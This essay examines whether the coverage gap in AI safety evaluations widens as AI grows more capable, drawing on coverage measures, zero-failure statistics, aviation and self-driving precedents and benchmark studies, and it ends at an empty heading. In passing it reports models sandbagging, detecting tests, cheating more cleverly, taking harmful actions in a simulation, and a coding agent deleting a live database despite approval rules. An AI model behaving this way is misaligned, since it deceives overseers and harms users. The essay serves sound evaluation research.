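# Does the gap between what AI evaluations cover and what deployed AI does widen as AI grows more capable?

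## What evaluations test and what deployed systems do

An evaluation of an AI system is a planned test, with set tasks or scenarios and a way of scoring what the system does. AI developers run evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes, specialist testing firms and some customers run their own. The results help them decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to add and what work to give it. After release, people use the model for far more kinds of work than any set of tests covers. Some researchers expect this gap to widen as AI grows more capable, because capable systems take on longer and more varied work than anyone can test. Others expect testing to keep up, because AI models can write and run tests themselves.

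### From scenario to score

Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models for developers, has defined evaluations as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". An evaluation starts with a question about the system, such as whether a coding assistant deletes files that its user wanted to keep. The evaluator writes scenarios where this could happen, each with an instruction, a set of files and perhaps a full disk, and decides in advance what counts as a failure. The system then attempts each scenario, and each attempt is called a run. A model's output varies between runs, so evaluators repeat each scenario several times. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommends this in its testing guide for engineers.

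The next step is to score the run. In the example, a short program could check whether the files still exist. For vaguer questions, such as whether the assistant misled its user, a human expert or an AI model, called a judge model, reads and scores the transcript, which is the complete record of what the system wrote, did and received in reply. The evaluator then adds up the scores and reports a rate, such as failures in 3% of runs.

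An evaluation's pass rate depends on the scoring rule as well as on the system. Anthropic's guide mentions a model that failed an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns that bugs in the test software can stop an agent from finishing a task, so the pass rate understates the agent's ability. The institute's staff therefore increasingly read transcripts alongside the scores.

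A benchmark is a published, fixed evaluation that people use to compare systems. Its fixed content makes comparison possible but also limits how long it stays useful. Once the best systems all score near the maximum, their scores no longer show which is better. This is called saturation.

### Tests of capability and tests of alignment

Capability tests measure what a system can do. In one, the AI Security Institute gave agents built on nine models 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which an agent must break into a prepared computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The tasks ranged from trivial to expert, so the number solved indicates how skilled a model is at hacking. Another common measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to complete tasks that the system is predicted to complete half the time.

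Alignment tests measure how a system tends to behave when it could behave otherwise. For example, the AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* simulates the position of a model that an AI company uses internally to help with safety research. A model might have every skill it needs to sabotage such research and never do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways human control over AI might fail, makes the general point that proof a system can complete a task reveals little about when the system will attempt it.

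A single success on a capability test shows that a system has an ability, at least under the conditions of the test, but no number of well-behaved runs on an alignment test can show that it lacks a bad tendency in conditions that nobody tried. Evidence of good alignment therefore depends heavily on the range of situations tested. Failure on a capability test is also weak evidence that a system lacks an ability, since models in some experiments have performed below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

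### From one answer to hours of work

A chatbot that answers one question is the simplest system to test, because the evaluator only has to send a prompt, read the reply and score it. This method works less well even for a conversation. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's research in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and the intention to target vulnerable people becomes clear only from the whole exchange.

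An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. Suppose a shop asks an agent to find out why its website loses orders. Over a few hours, with little supervision, the agent reads the code, queries the customer database, edits several files, runs the site's own checks and writes to a supplier. Each action changes the situation the agent faces next. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) that a single coding task of this kind can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on, or alter, things outside the conversation. To test the shop's agent faithfully, an evaluator needs copies or convincing imitations of the code, the database and the supplier.

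*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of the software that developers wrap around a model to let it act, concludes that testing the bare model alone mischaracterises the safety of a model that will work as an agent. In the study, the measured safety of models differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. Evaluators have responded by building longer tests. *Transect* (2026), a paper on keeping such tests observable, reports that agents in current evaluations can produce millions and sometimes billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

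A developer cannot list in advance all the settings in which its model will work. The model has no single function and will attempt whatever a user can describe. Other companies buy access to it and build their own products with their own instructions, data and permissions. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. The report adds that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, which makes it hard for developers and regulators to know the full range of uses. Some use also begins before release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal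 testing.

A released system's deployment breadth is the range of tasks, settings and lengths of work people use it for. Its deployment distribution is how often each kind of task and setting occurs. Coverage is how much of the deployment breadth the evaluations sample, under a stated measure. The coverage gap is the part they do not sample, as a share or as an absolute amount.

Representativeness, a separate property, is how closely the mix of test cases matches the mix of cases in deployment. A suite of 99 coding tasks and one legal task includes both kinds of work but represents a law firm's use very badly. A random sample of the firm's requests would match the mix well but could still miss a rare kind of request.

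### Why untested use matters for safety

Developers and buyers choose between models largely by the behaviour they have observed, because researchers cannot yet reliably explain from a model's inner workings why it produces a given output. Bengio and colleagues report that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations. Buyers have even less to go on, since they often see only published scores. Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest, points out that a business relying on scores from single questions cannot see how models differ under longer attacks.

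Two models could both behave well in all of 1,000 test scenarios for different reasons. One may have learned to respect its users' wishes across a wide range of situations, while the other learned something narrower that produces the same behavior only in situations like the tests. Their scores are identical, so anyone who decides based on scores will treat them as equally safe. The difference will appear only in situations the tests did not cover. Wider coverage helps because it leaves fewer situations where that difference can go undetected.

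The second model need not be deceitful. Developers fix the failures that their tests reveal, so any others remain. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which a safety-trained model refused a harmful request but complied when the researchers put it in the past tense. They also describe a study in which researchers further trained models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. The researchers produced this change on purpose, so the study does not show how often it happens in ordinary development, but it does show that a benchmark score can barely move while behaviour that matters to users gets worse.

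In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, models behave well under observation partly because they are being observed. A related difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

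A simulated test might make a model look either better or worse than it would be in use. Anthropic placed two of its newer models in a simulated copy of an earlier security incident, and both sometimes took harmful actions, but only after stating that their environment was simulated. The company was therefore cautious about how far the result applies to real systems.

Developers have seen failures of this general kind in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained to work alone for long periods. Staff observed unwanted behaviour that the pre-release evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It explained that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, in ways that tests designed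 for shorter work may miss. The account covers only one model and comes from the company that made it, though OpenAI had little to gain from reporting that its own tests fell short.

### Two claims about growth

The argument that the gap widens with capability is that people give better systems longer jobs and new kinds of job, so each test samples less of the range of use. Each added step multiplies the ways a job can go, which is why *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, calls exhaustive testing of long tasks intractable. Long runs also cost more, so evaluators can afford fewer of them.

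In a November post, Apollo Research (2024) wrote that the available evaluations were too few and not good enough to identify what existing and near-future models can do. It called this shortfall the "evals gap" and expected it to grow unless people put more effort into closing it. Williams and colleagues write that most pre-release safety evaluations "generally have insufficient coverage", are unrepresentative and are recognisable as tests. They are describing present practice and do not claim that the shortfall must grow. As a remedy, they propose testing a new model by replaying records of real conversations.

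The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports only part of the claim that the gap widens. Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" to mean that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Narrow coverage is only one possible cause of poor prediction. For example, a multiple-choice test that a model can pass by shortcuts predicts badly however many subjects it includes. The report holds that the diversity of possible uses makes it very difficult to design tests for every way of failing. It also finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, but it attributes this to models that recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. It does not measure whether the untested part of real use has grown.

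The opposing claim is that AI-generated evaluations can grow as fast as the uses of AI. In these evaluations, an AI model writes the test scenarios and usually runs and scores them too. Anthropic made a case for them when it released Bloom, a tool that turns a description of one behaviour into a suite of test scenarios. The company argued that evaluations generally take a long time to develop and then risk becoming obsolete, either because they leak into the training data of new models or because capabilities outgrow them. Its researchers used Bloom to prepare tests of four behaviours, including sabotage during long tasks, in a few days, and applied them to 16 models. If human labour is the bottleneck in testing and AI can replace much of it, then progress in AI increases the supply of tests as well as the uses of AI.

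Anthropic makes a more modest claim, that researchers need faster and more scalable ways to build evaluations, and it offers evidence of speed. It does not compare the range of Bloom's scenarios with the range of real use, so the broader claim extrapolates from that evidence.

Other people are optimistic about coverage without relying on AI to write the tests. Apollo Research thought more money and research could close the gap. A reply in the discussion thread *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated* compared achieving good coverage to getting from the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, to GPT-3.5. The reply's writer saw both as mostly more of the same work, though with many design choices and a good deal of money, and conceded that the argument was not conclusive.

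Few people on either side deny that a gap exists today. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus that there is one and that it needs closing promptly. But the two claims concern how fast use and testing grow, and a gap of any size today could be widening or narrowing. Finding out which requires measuring the breadth of use and the breadth of testing on the same scale at two or more dates. The speed of writing tests does not show whether the gap is narrowing, because a tool that produces 1,000 new scenarios in an afternoon adds little coverage if they all vary a situation that evaluators had already tested.

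## Four measures of coverage, and when a gap widens

To find out whether the coverage gap is widening, an evaluator must first decide what to count. At least four measures are reasonable, and they can rank the same sets of tests in different orders.

### Four ways to count

Kind coverage is the share of task kinds, among those people give the system, that the evaluations test at least once. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, use a measure of this type. They had a language model assign each benchmark task to branches of a classification of work, then calculated the percentage of branches with at least one task. The result depends heavily on the classification. The same benchmarks covered 56.5% of branches when work was classified by occupation and 85.4% when it was classified by skill, because a task from one narrow occupation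 can exercise several general skills.

Use coverage is the share of actual use that falls in tested kinds. Each kind counts in proportion to how often people ask for it, so the evaluator needs records of use, or a good estimate, as well as a list of kinds.

The detectable failure rate is the lowest rate of failure that the tests would very probably reveal. A lower figure is better, and more runs lower it. A system that fails one time in 20 has about a 21% chance of passing all of 30 runs, so 30 passes cannot rule that rate out.

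Harm-weighted coverage weights each kind by the damage its failures could do, calculated as how often people use it multiplied by the damage from one failure. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, include such weights in their scoring. The weighted score estimates average behaviour in deployment if the weights match how often each scenario occurs there. If the evaluator gives extra weight to scenarios with severe consequences, the score is an assessment of risk instead.

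Suppose a company's staff use an AI assistant for ten kinds of task. Of every 1,000 requests, 800 are to draft or summarise emails (two kinds), 190 are for seven other kinds of office task, and 10 are to pay an invoice. A failure costs the company $1 with an email, $10 with one of the seven other tasks and $500 with a payment. If every kind were equally likely to fail, payments would cause about 65% of the losses and emails about 10%. The table compares three ways to spend 300 test runs. Its failure rates, which are derived later in this section, assume that no run failed and use a 95% confidence level.

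| How the evaluator spends 300 runs | Kinds touched | Use in tested kinds | Detectable failure rate in each tested kind | Possible harm in tested kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two email tasks, 150 runs each | 20% | 80% | about 2% | about 10% |
| All ten kinds, 30 runs each | 100% | 100% | about 10% | 100% |
| Payments only, 300 runs | 10% | 1% | about 1% | about 65% |

The even spread gets the maximum score on three measures. Yet if the assistant got one payment in 50 wrong, the spread's 30 payment runs would miss the fault about 55% of the time. The payments-only tests would almost certainly find it, although they cover only one kind of task, which makes up 1% of use.

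All four measures also depend on which behaviour the evaluator looks for. Tests could touch every office task and score only whether the assistant finished the job. They would then provide no evidence on whether it deceives its users or sabotages their work. Rereading old transcripts for signs of deception helps only if the scenarios gave the system a reason and an opportunity to deceive. Qi and colleagues divide trustworthiness into five properties:

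- reliability
- robustness to hostile or faulty input
- safety, meaning respect for permissions
- social and ethical alignment
- operational integrity, such as recovery when a tool fails

They hold that evaluators must assess each property over a representative range of scenarios. A measure of coverage should therefore count pairs, each combining a kind of task with a behaviour. With 1,000 kinds of task and two behaviours, ordinary error and sabotage, there are 2,000 pairs. An evaluator who tests 400 kinds for error, and 50 of those for sabotage as well, has tested 40% of the kinds but only 22.5% of the pairs, and only 5% of the pairs that involve sabotage.

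### When the share and the amount move apart

The gap can narrow as a share of tasks while growing in absolute number. Suppose people use a system for 1,000 kinds of task and evaluators test 400 of them. A few years later, people use its successor for 3,000 kinds and evaluators test 1,500. The untested share has fallen from 60% to 50%, while the number of untested kinds has risen from 600 to 1,500.

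If B is the number of kinds in use and T is the number tested, the tested share is T/B, which falls only when B grows by a larger factor than T. In the example, B trebled while T grew 3.75-fold, so the share rose. The untested amount is B − T, which grows whenever users add more kinds than evaluators do. Here it grew because users added 2,000 and evaluators added 1,100. Evaluators would have needed 1,200 tested kinds at the later date to keep the share at 40%, and 2,400 to keep the untested amount at 600.

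The tested share can rise while the number of untested kinds also rises, and this happens across a wide range of growth rates. If 40% of the kinds in use are tested, it happens whenever the percentage growth of tested kinds is higher than that of kinds in use, but less than 2.5 times as high. The upper limit is one divided by the tested share. At a share of 90% it drops to about 1.1 times, so the range is narrow only for evaluators who already test nearly everything.

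People who say that the gap widens with capability may therefore mean either that the untested amount grows or that the untested share grows. The first claim is much easier to satisfy, because the amount can grow even while the share shrinks. A buyer who wants to know whether a typical request resembles something in the tests should look at the share, preferably the share of use. A regulator worried about a single catastrophic failure has more reason to look at the amount, because every untested kind of task is another place where such a failure could occur.

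The same arithmetic applies to use coverage. If coverage rises from 80% to 90% while use grows from 1 million requests to 10 million, the number of requests of untested kinds rises from 200,000 to 1 million.

Any comparison between two dates must also use the same rule to draw up the list at both. An evaluator who counted "writing code" as one kind in the earlier year and each of 50 programming languages as a kind in the later one would find 49 more kinds even if what people do had not changed.

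### Kinds of task missing from the record

Nobody has a complete list of the kinds of task people give an AI system. A developer may have a log of real tasks, but some future tasks will be of kinds that the log lacks. The Good–Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the share of future tasks that will be of these missing kinds. The estimate is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the log, divided by the number of tasks in the log. If 1,200 kinds occur once among 10,000 logged tasks, the estimate is 12%.

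This works because a task that is the only one of its kind in the log would have been new if the log had held only the other 9,999. That is true of 1,200 of the 10,000 tasks, or 12%. This proportion is a good estimate of how often the next task will be new, provided that the log is a random sample and that people's use does not change.

The estimate implies that evaluators who wrote a test for every kind of use in this log would cover at most about 88% of further use. The estimate does not give the number of missing kinds, since the other 12% could consist of 50 moderately rare kinds or 50,000 very rare ones. It also does not measure harm, and a rare kind may be dangerous.

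A developer could check whether use is spreading out by comparing the estimate for two random logs of the same size, taken on different dates and sorted by the same rule. Equal size matters because a larger log usually has a smaller proportion of one-off kinds, even if use hasn't changed. The sorting rule matters because with fine enough distinctions, every task is the only one of its kind and the estimate becomes 100%.

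### What a clean test record allows

Touching a kind of task once is very weak evidence that the system handles it safely. To find out how many runs are enough, suppose that a system fails at a constant rate p, that the runs are independent, and that they come from the same mix of tasks as real use. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the evaluator treats a failure rate as ruled out if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

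(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs is p ≈ 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have seen no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no deaths in 60 operations has shown only that the risk of death is probably below 5%.

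An evaluator who sees no failures in 1,000 runs can claim a failure rate below about 0.3%. If people then use the system 10 million times, it could still fail about 30,000 times. To limit expected failures to 100 in 10 million uses, the rate must be at most 1 in 100,000, and the same calculation then requires 300,000 runs without a failure. That many runs may be practical for questions with one-line answers but far too many for jobs that take an agent several hours.

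More generally, the number of clean runs needed is 3 × V / F, where V is the volume of use and F is the number of failures people will tolerate. If F stays fixed, the runs needed grow in proportion to use. A system with 700 million uses a week and a tolerance of 100 failures a week would need 21 million clean runs. The gap on this measure can therefore widen as use grows, even if the system takes on no new kinds of task.

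This holds only if people care about the number of failures. For a clumsy sentence in an email, a constant rate is probably good enough, and the number of runs needed does not grow. For severe harms, the number of failures matters more. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the requirement that a critical aircraft system have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, they calculate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

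The bound applies to the average over all use, so it can hide a kind of task that always goes wrong. Suppose one use in 1,000 is a task of this kind. A random set of 1,000 test runs has about a 37% chance of including no such task, but these tasks would cause about 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. The bound also holds only if test runs resemble real ones. They don't if, for example, the model recognises a test and behaves better.

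Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper on medical risk, points out that the pessimism compounds when several bounds are combined. If an evaluator does 100 runs without a failure on each of ten equally common kinds, the bound for each kind is 3%, and so is the average of those bounds. Pooling the 1,000 runs gives a bound of 0.3% for the same mix. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more broadly that it is "better to be candid than conservative". On this view, the evaluator should state what they already believed about the failure rate and update it, because a deliberately cautious bound can lead to bad decisions when it is used in later calculations. The objection is strong for AI systems if the evaluator has good grounds for the earlier belief.

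### The argument from aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers of safety-critical systems have already worked through this arithmetic. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such software fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for a single failure.

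Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could do better by fixing each bug they found and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to experimental data on six programs. For one program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Frequent faults show up early, so the remaining ones are rare and each repair improves the system less.

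Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian analysis. If observers start with no information about a program and it then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, they would first have to observe a billion hours without failure. The alternative is to start with strong confidence in the program. In one of their examples, testers who can run the program for only 1,000 hours and want a median time to failure of 1 million hours must believe before testing that the median is roughly 1 million hours.

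Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by the human rate) without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, over about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

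Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rates takes far less driving. Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at 1.6 million miles without a reported crash and 3.9 million without a reported injury. Their argument therefore concerns rare failures, and testing can still establish how often common ones occur.

They also found that a vehicle becomes harder to assess as it improves. To estimate a failure rate to within 20%, a tester needs to see about 96 failures. For an AI system that fails once in 100 runs, that takes about 9,600 runs, and for one that fails once in 10,000 runs, it takes about 960,000. Making an AI system more reliable can therefore increase the testing needed to measure its reliability, even if people use it for the same work.

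### Replies to the argument

One reply is that testing doesn't have to supply all the evidence of safety. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) propose a way to count other evidence without exaggerating it. Before the road tests, the assessor states how confident they are that the vehicle meets an engineering goal stricter than the required failure rate. This confidence might come from simulations, or from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior beliefs consistent with the assessor's statement.

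For the earlier target of 1 failure in 100,000 uses, the method can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the true failure rate is at most 1 in 10 million, about 75,000 clean runs raise the probability that the system meets the target to 95%. That is a quarter of the 300,000 runs that the rule of three requires, although, as Zhao and colleagues stress, "confidence" means different things in the two approaches. If the assessor starts at 50% confidence, the method requires about 297,000 runs, almost as many as the rule of three.

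The assessor must be able to justify the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer who knows only that its methods succeeded on all n earlier products. The expected chance of success on the next product is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight justify 90%. But this requires evidence that all eight products met the target, and the new one must resemble them. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that successive software products are similar enough. There is at least as much reason to doubt it when an AI model has abilities that its predecessors lacked. Zhao and colleagues accept that some reliability targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

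Another reply is that computers can run tests much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli accepted this for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 days, compared with more than a million years for a flight-control system. They thought the exception had little practical value, partly because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and testers must also determine whether each answer is correct. AI systems fit the exception better than flight controls do, since an evaluator can run many copies in parallel and use a judge model to score their answers. An agent that works for hours on each task fits it less well than a chatbot.

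Simulation has made very large numbers of tests possible. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020, Waymo's self-driving cars had covered more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The simulated distance is over 36 times the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required, if a simulated mile counts as a real one. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument and agreed that faster and cheaper computers had relaxed the limit on the amount of testing. They thought this made doubts about the test software and the method for recognising a wrong answer more important. They also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that testing can never establish a failure rate below some fixed figure such as 1 in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing people can pay for.

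Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

Testers can also concentrate on dangerous situations instead of sampling ordinary use. Suppose a certain hazard arises in 1 of every 10,000 uses, and the system handles it correctly in all 3,000 test runs. Its failure rate within the hazard is below about 1 in 1,000, so this hazard causes failures in fewer than about 1 in 10 million uses. Random sampling would need about 30 million runs without a failure to support the same bound. However, testers can use this method only if they have thought of the hazard and know how often it occurs. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*,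 modelled the choice for self-driving cars and found that neither scenario tests nor accumulated mileage is better in all conditions.

In *Automated Driving System Safety*, Young (2020), of a driving-safety consultancy, disputes RAND's mileage estimate. Young concludes from crash data that a few million miles are typically enough to validate a self-driving fleet against a criterion for fatal crashes. Sweden is an exception, requiring 1.9 billion miles because human drivers there have few fatal crashes. Young and RAND apply different criteria, so their totals are not directly comparable. The Swedish figure still fits the pattern Kalra and Paddock described, that a stricter safety standard requires more evidence.

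One can also accept the statistics but question what decision-makers should do about them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* estimates that self-driving cars would save 1.1 million lives by 2070 in one scenario, in which they go on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver and then improve. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommended pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. The case for early release is strong if the first version is already safer than what it replaces, but a developer also needs evidence that it is safer.

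Safety engineers still debate the argument. In a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list, Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called the RAND report dated, but his reasons make the task harder. Each software update and each change in the surroundings may invalidate the miles already driven, and a low average can hide concentrations of risk that the public will not accept. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the calculations had not aged and that they agree with the aerospace papers published more than 20 years before. Both points apply to AI models. The rule of three is as valid for a new model as for an old one, but a developer that replaces its model every few months may have to restart its count of clean runs each time.

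## How much of real work existing benchmarks touch

The rule of three applies only to kinds of task that somebody has tested. To find out how much human work that leaves out, Wang and colleagues compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. Their comparison, published in March 2026, measures kind coverage only at that date.

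### Matching benchmark tasks to occupations

Wang and colleagues included a benchmark if the system had to act in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and at least some of the tasks corresponded to real work. They classified the tasks by domain, using O*NET's 23 job families, such as management or law, and by skill, using a classification with 41 activities at its finest level, such as getting information. GPT-5 read each task's instructions and chose every branch of the two classifications that applied.

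The coverage of 56.5% by domain and 85.4% by skill corresponds to 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities. Every benchmark's domain figure is a multiple of 1/23, so the researchers appear to have counted job families, although their classification also lists 743 occupations that involve computer use. Counting occupations would probably give a much lower figure, because a family counts as covered when a benchmark touches any one of its occupations.

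GPT-5 labelled only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. To save money, the researchers drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added almost nothing to coverage. Shuffling the order of the sampled tasks 500 times hardly changed the result. The sample could still have missed a family that appears in one task in 10,000, so true coverage may be somewhat higher.

The researchers also checked GPT-5's labels against human judgement on 90 randomly chosen tasks and found 90.9% agreement for domains and 89.3% for skills. The paper's appendix instead gives 92% and 93%, and describes a larger sample. Most disagreements arose from vague instructions. For example, building a music recommendation system could belong to media because of its content or to computing because of its method.

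### Size and range

The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to how much work it touches, as five of the 43 show.

| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Job families touched | Activities touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional tasks of economic value | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| AssistantBench | Time-consuming web searches | 214 | 43.5% | 17.1% |
| SWE-bench | Repairs to software | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
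| WebShop | Online shopping | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| ColBench | Collaborative programming and design | 20,020 | 43.5% | 48.8% |

SWE-bench has ten times as many tasks as GDPval but touches only 3 job families, compared with 11 for GDPval. Its designers took every task from problems reported in software projects, so another 2,000 tasks from the same source would mostly touch the same families. All 43 benchmarks together touch 13 families, only two more than GDPval alone. ColBench touches nearly as many families as GDPval and has about 90 times as many tasks, but Wang and colleagues found that many automatically generated benchmarks, including ColBench, contain only simplified fragments of real work.

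### Where the tests cluster

Most testing effort goes into computing and mathematics, mainly programming. Wang and colleagues put this domain at 7.6% of US employment, while Anthropic (2026), in a June report on how people use Claude, puts it at 4%. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of benchmark examples cover management. The corresponding figures are 70% and 0.3% for law, and 71% and 0.7% for architecture and engineering.

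Benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. Many tasks test getting information or working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the researchers weight each skill by its importance in each job. Few tasks involve dealing with other people, though almost every job does. The domains with few tasks also tend to have simpler ones. When the researchers divided records of agents' work into steps, most tasks outside computing, business and office work had six steps or fewer.

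Wang and colleagues accept that programming ability carries over to some extent, because software can do part of the work of many occupations, but they argue that programming tests miss what is particular to other fields. Their count excludes single-step tests, such as answering a question, though they note that many of the neglected domains already have good ones. It also excludes the private evaluations that developers run before release. The 56.5% therefore applies to published agent benchmarks, and coverage across all evaluations could be considerably higher.

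A single task is enough for a whole family to count as covered, which raises the coverage figure. Law therefore adds as much to the figure as computing does, though it accounts for only 0.3% of the examples. That is about 58 of 19,179, a total that apparently counts each task once for every domain it belongs to. If a system attempted 58 legal tasks once each and never failed, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above about 5%, and only for legal work that resembles those tasks.

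Labelling errors can also inflate the figure. A wrong label can make an untouched family look covered, while a missing label doesn't change the figure if another task touches the same family. If 9% of the 19,179 labels were wrong and the errors were random, about 1,700 wrong labels would have been spread across all 23 families. Ten families have no labels, so the errors are probably between neighbouring domains, as in the music example, and distort the total less than you might expect from their number.

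### Why evaluators test what they can score

Wang and colleagues attribute the clustering to "methodological convenience". Evaluators favour work that they can specify in a short instruction and check automatically. A program can test whether repaired software works. It may take a year to learn whether a manager was right to reorganise a department, and people may still disagree then.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this selection step by step in *OmniStepBench*. To help companies choose between models, they built a benchmark from 22 existing ones using three filters. The first kept only tasks for which they could specify the files an agent should produce and define a reliable scorer. The second removed easy tasks, including single-step tasks that a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved three times out of three. For the third, they picked tasks by hand to keep a broad range of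 each source benchmark's categories, which left 233 tasks.

Each filter is sensible, but together they make the benchmark less representative of ordinary use. They remove tasks that have no clear scorer, as well as easy requests, which may be very common in deployment. The third filter preserves the range of earlier benchmarks, so it also leaves out the work they left out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks cannot represent the full diversity of what agents do.

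The same selection happens even when evaluators begin with real jobs. In *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, Terzolo, Yi and colleagues took jobs from a freelance marketplace, kept those with a fixed price and a single milestone, and then ran an automated feasibility check. This excluded jobs with several stages, where a client is more likely to change the requirements partway through.

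Judge models could widen the range of tasks that benchmarks can score, because they can assess work that no simple program can check. Liu and colleagues used one for open-ended tasks, then audited its scores with a second model. They found 143 positive scores that the run records and final files did not support. Typical cases included credit for empty outputs. Such errors were uncommon among the benchmark's 9,218 runs, but the audit checked only scores that met preset warning signs, so it may have missed others.

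Choosing benchmark tasks because they are easy to score probably matters more for safety than the percentages suggest. If an expert evaluator cannot tell whether a piece of work is good, its user often cannot either, so the tasks that evaluators drop are disproportionately those in which a failure would go unnoticed.

The gap also concerns which aspects of a task evaluators examine. Qi and colleagues rated seven well-known benchmarks on eight dimensions. Three of these concern the conditions of deployment: operational limits such as time and budget, social context, and how serious the consequences of an action are. Of the 21 ratings on these three dimensions, 17 are "minimal", four are "partial" and none is "primary", the highest rating. All seven benchmarks are rated "minimal" for social context.

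The researchers chose the seven benchmarks themselves, and these ratings are their own qualitative judgements. Wang and colleagues' larger collection includes two benchmarks of social behaviour, one of which, Sotopia, touches 39.1% of job families. Including it would have made the result for social context less bleak.

The finding about consequences is harder to dismiss because it applies even to programming, the work with the most tests. Qi and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a live database with the records of more than 1,000 users. The agent's instructions required human approval for any change, and the company had frozen its code at the time. A benchmark that has an agent repair an isolated copy of some software can't show whether the agent would delete a live database, because the agent doesn't have access to one.

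### What people ask AI to do

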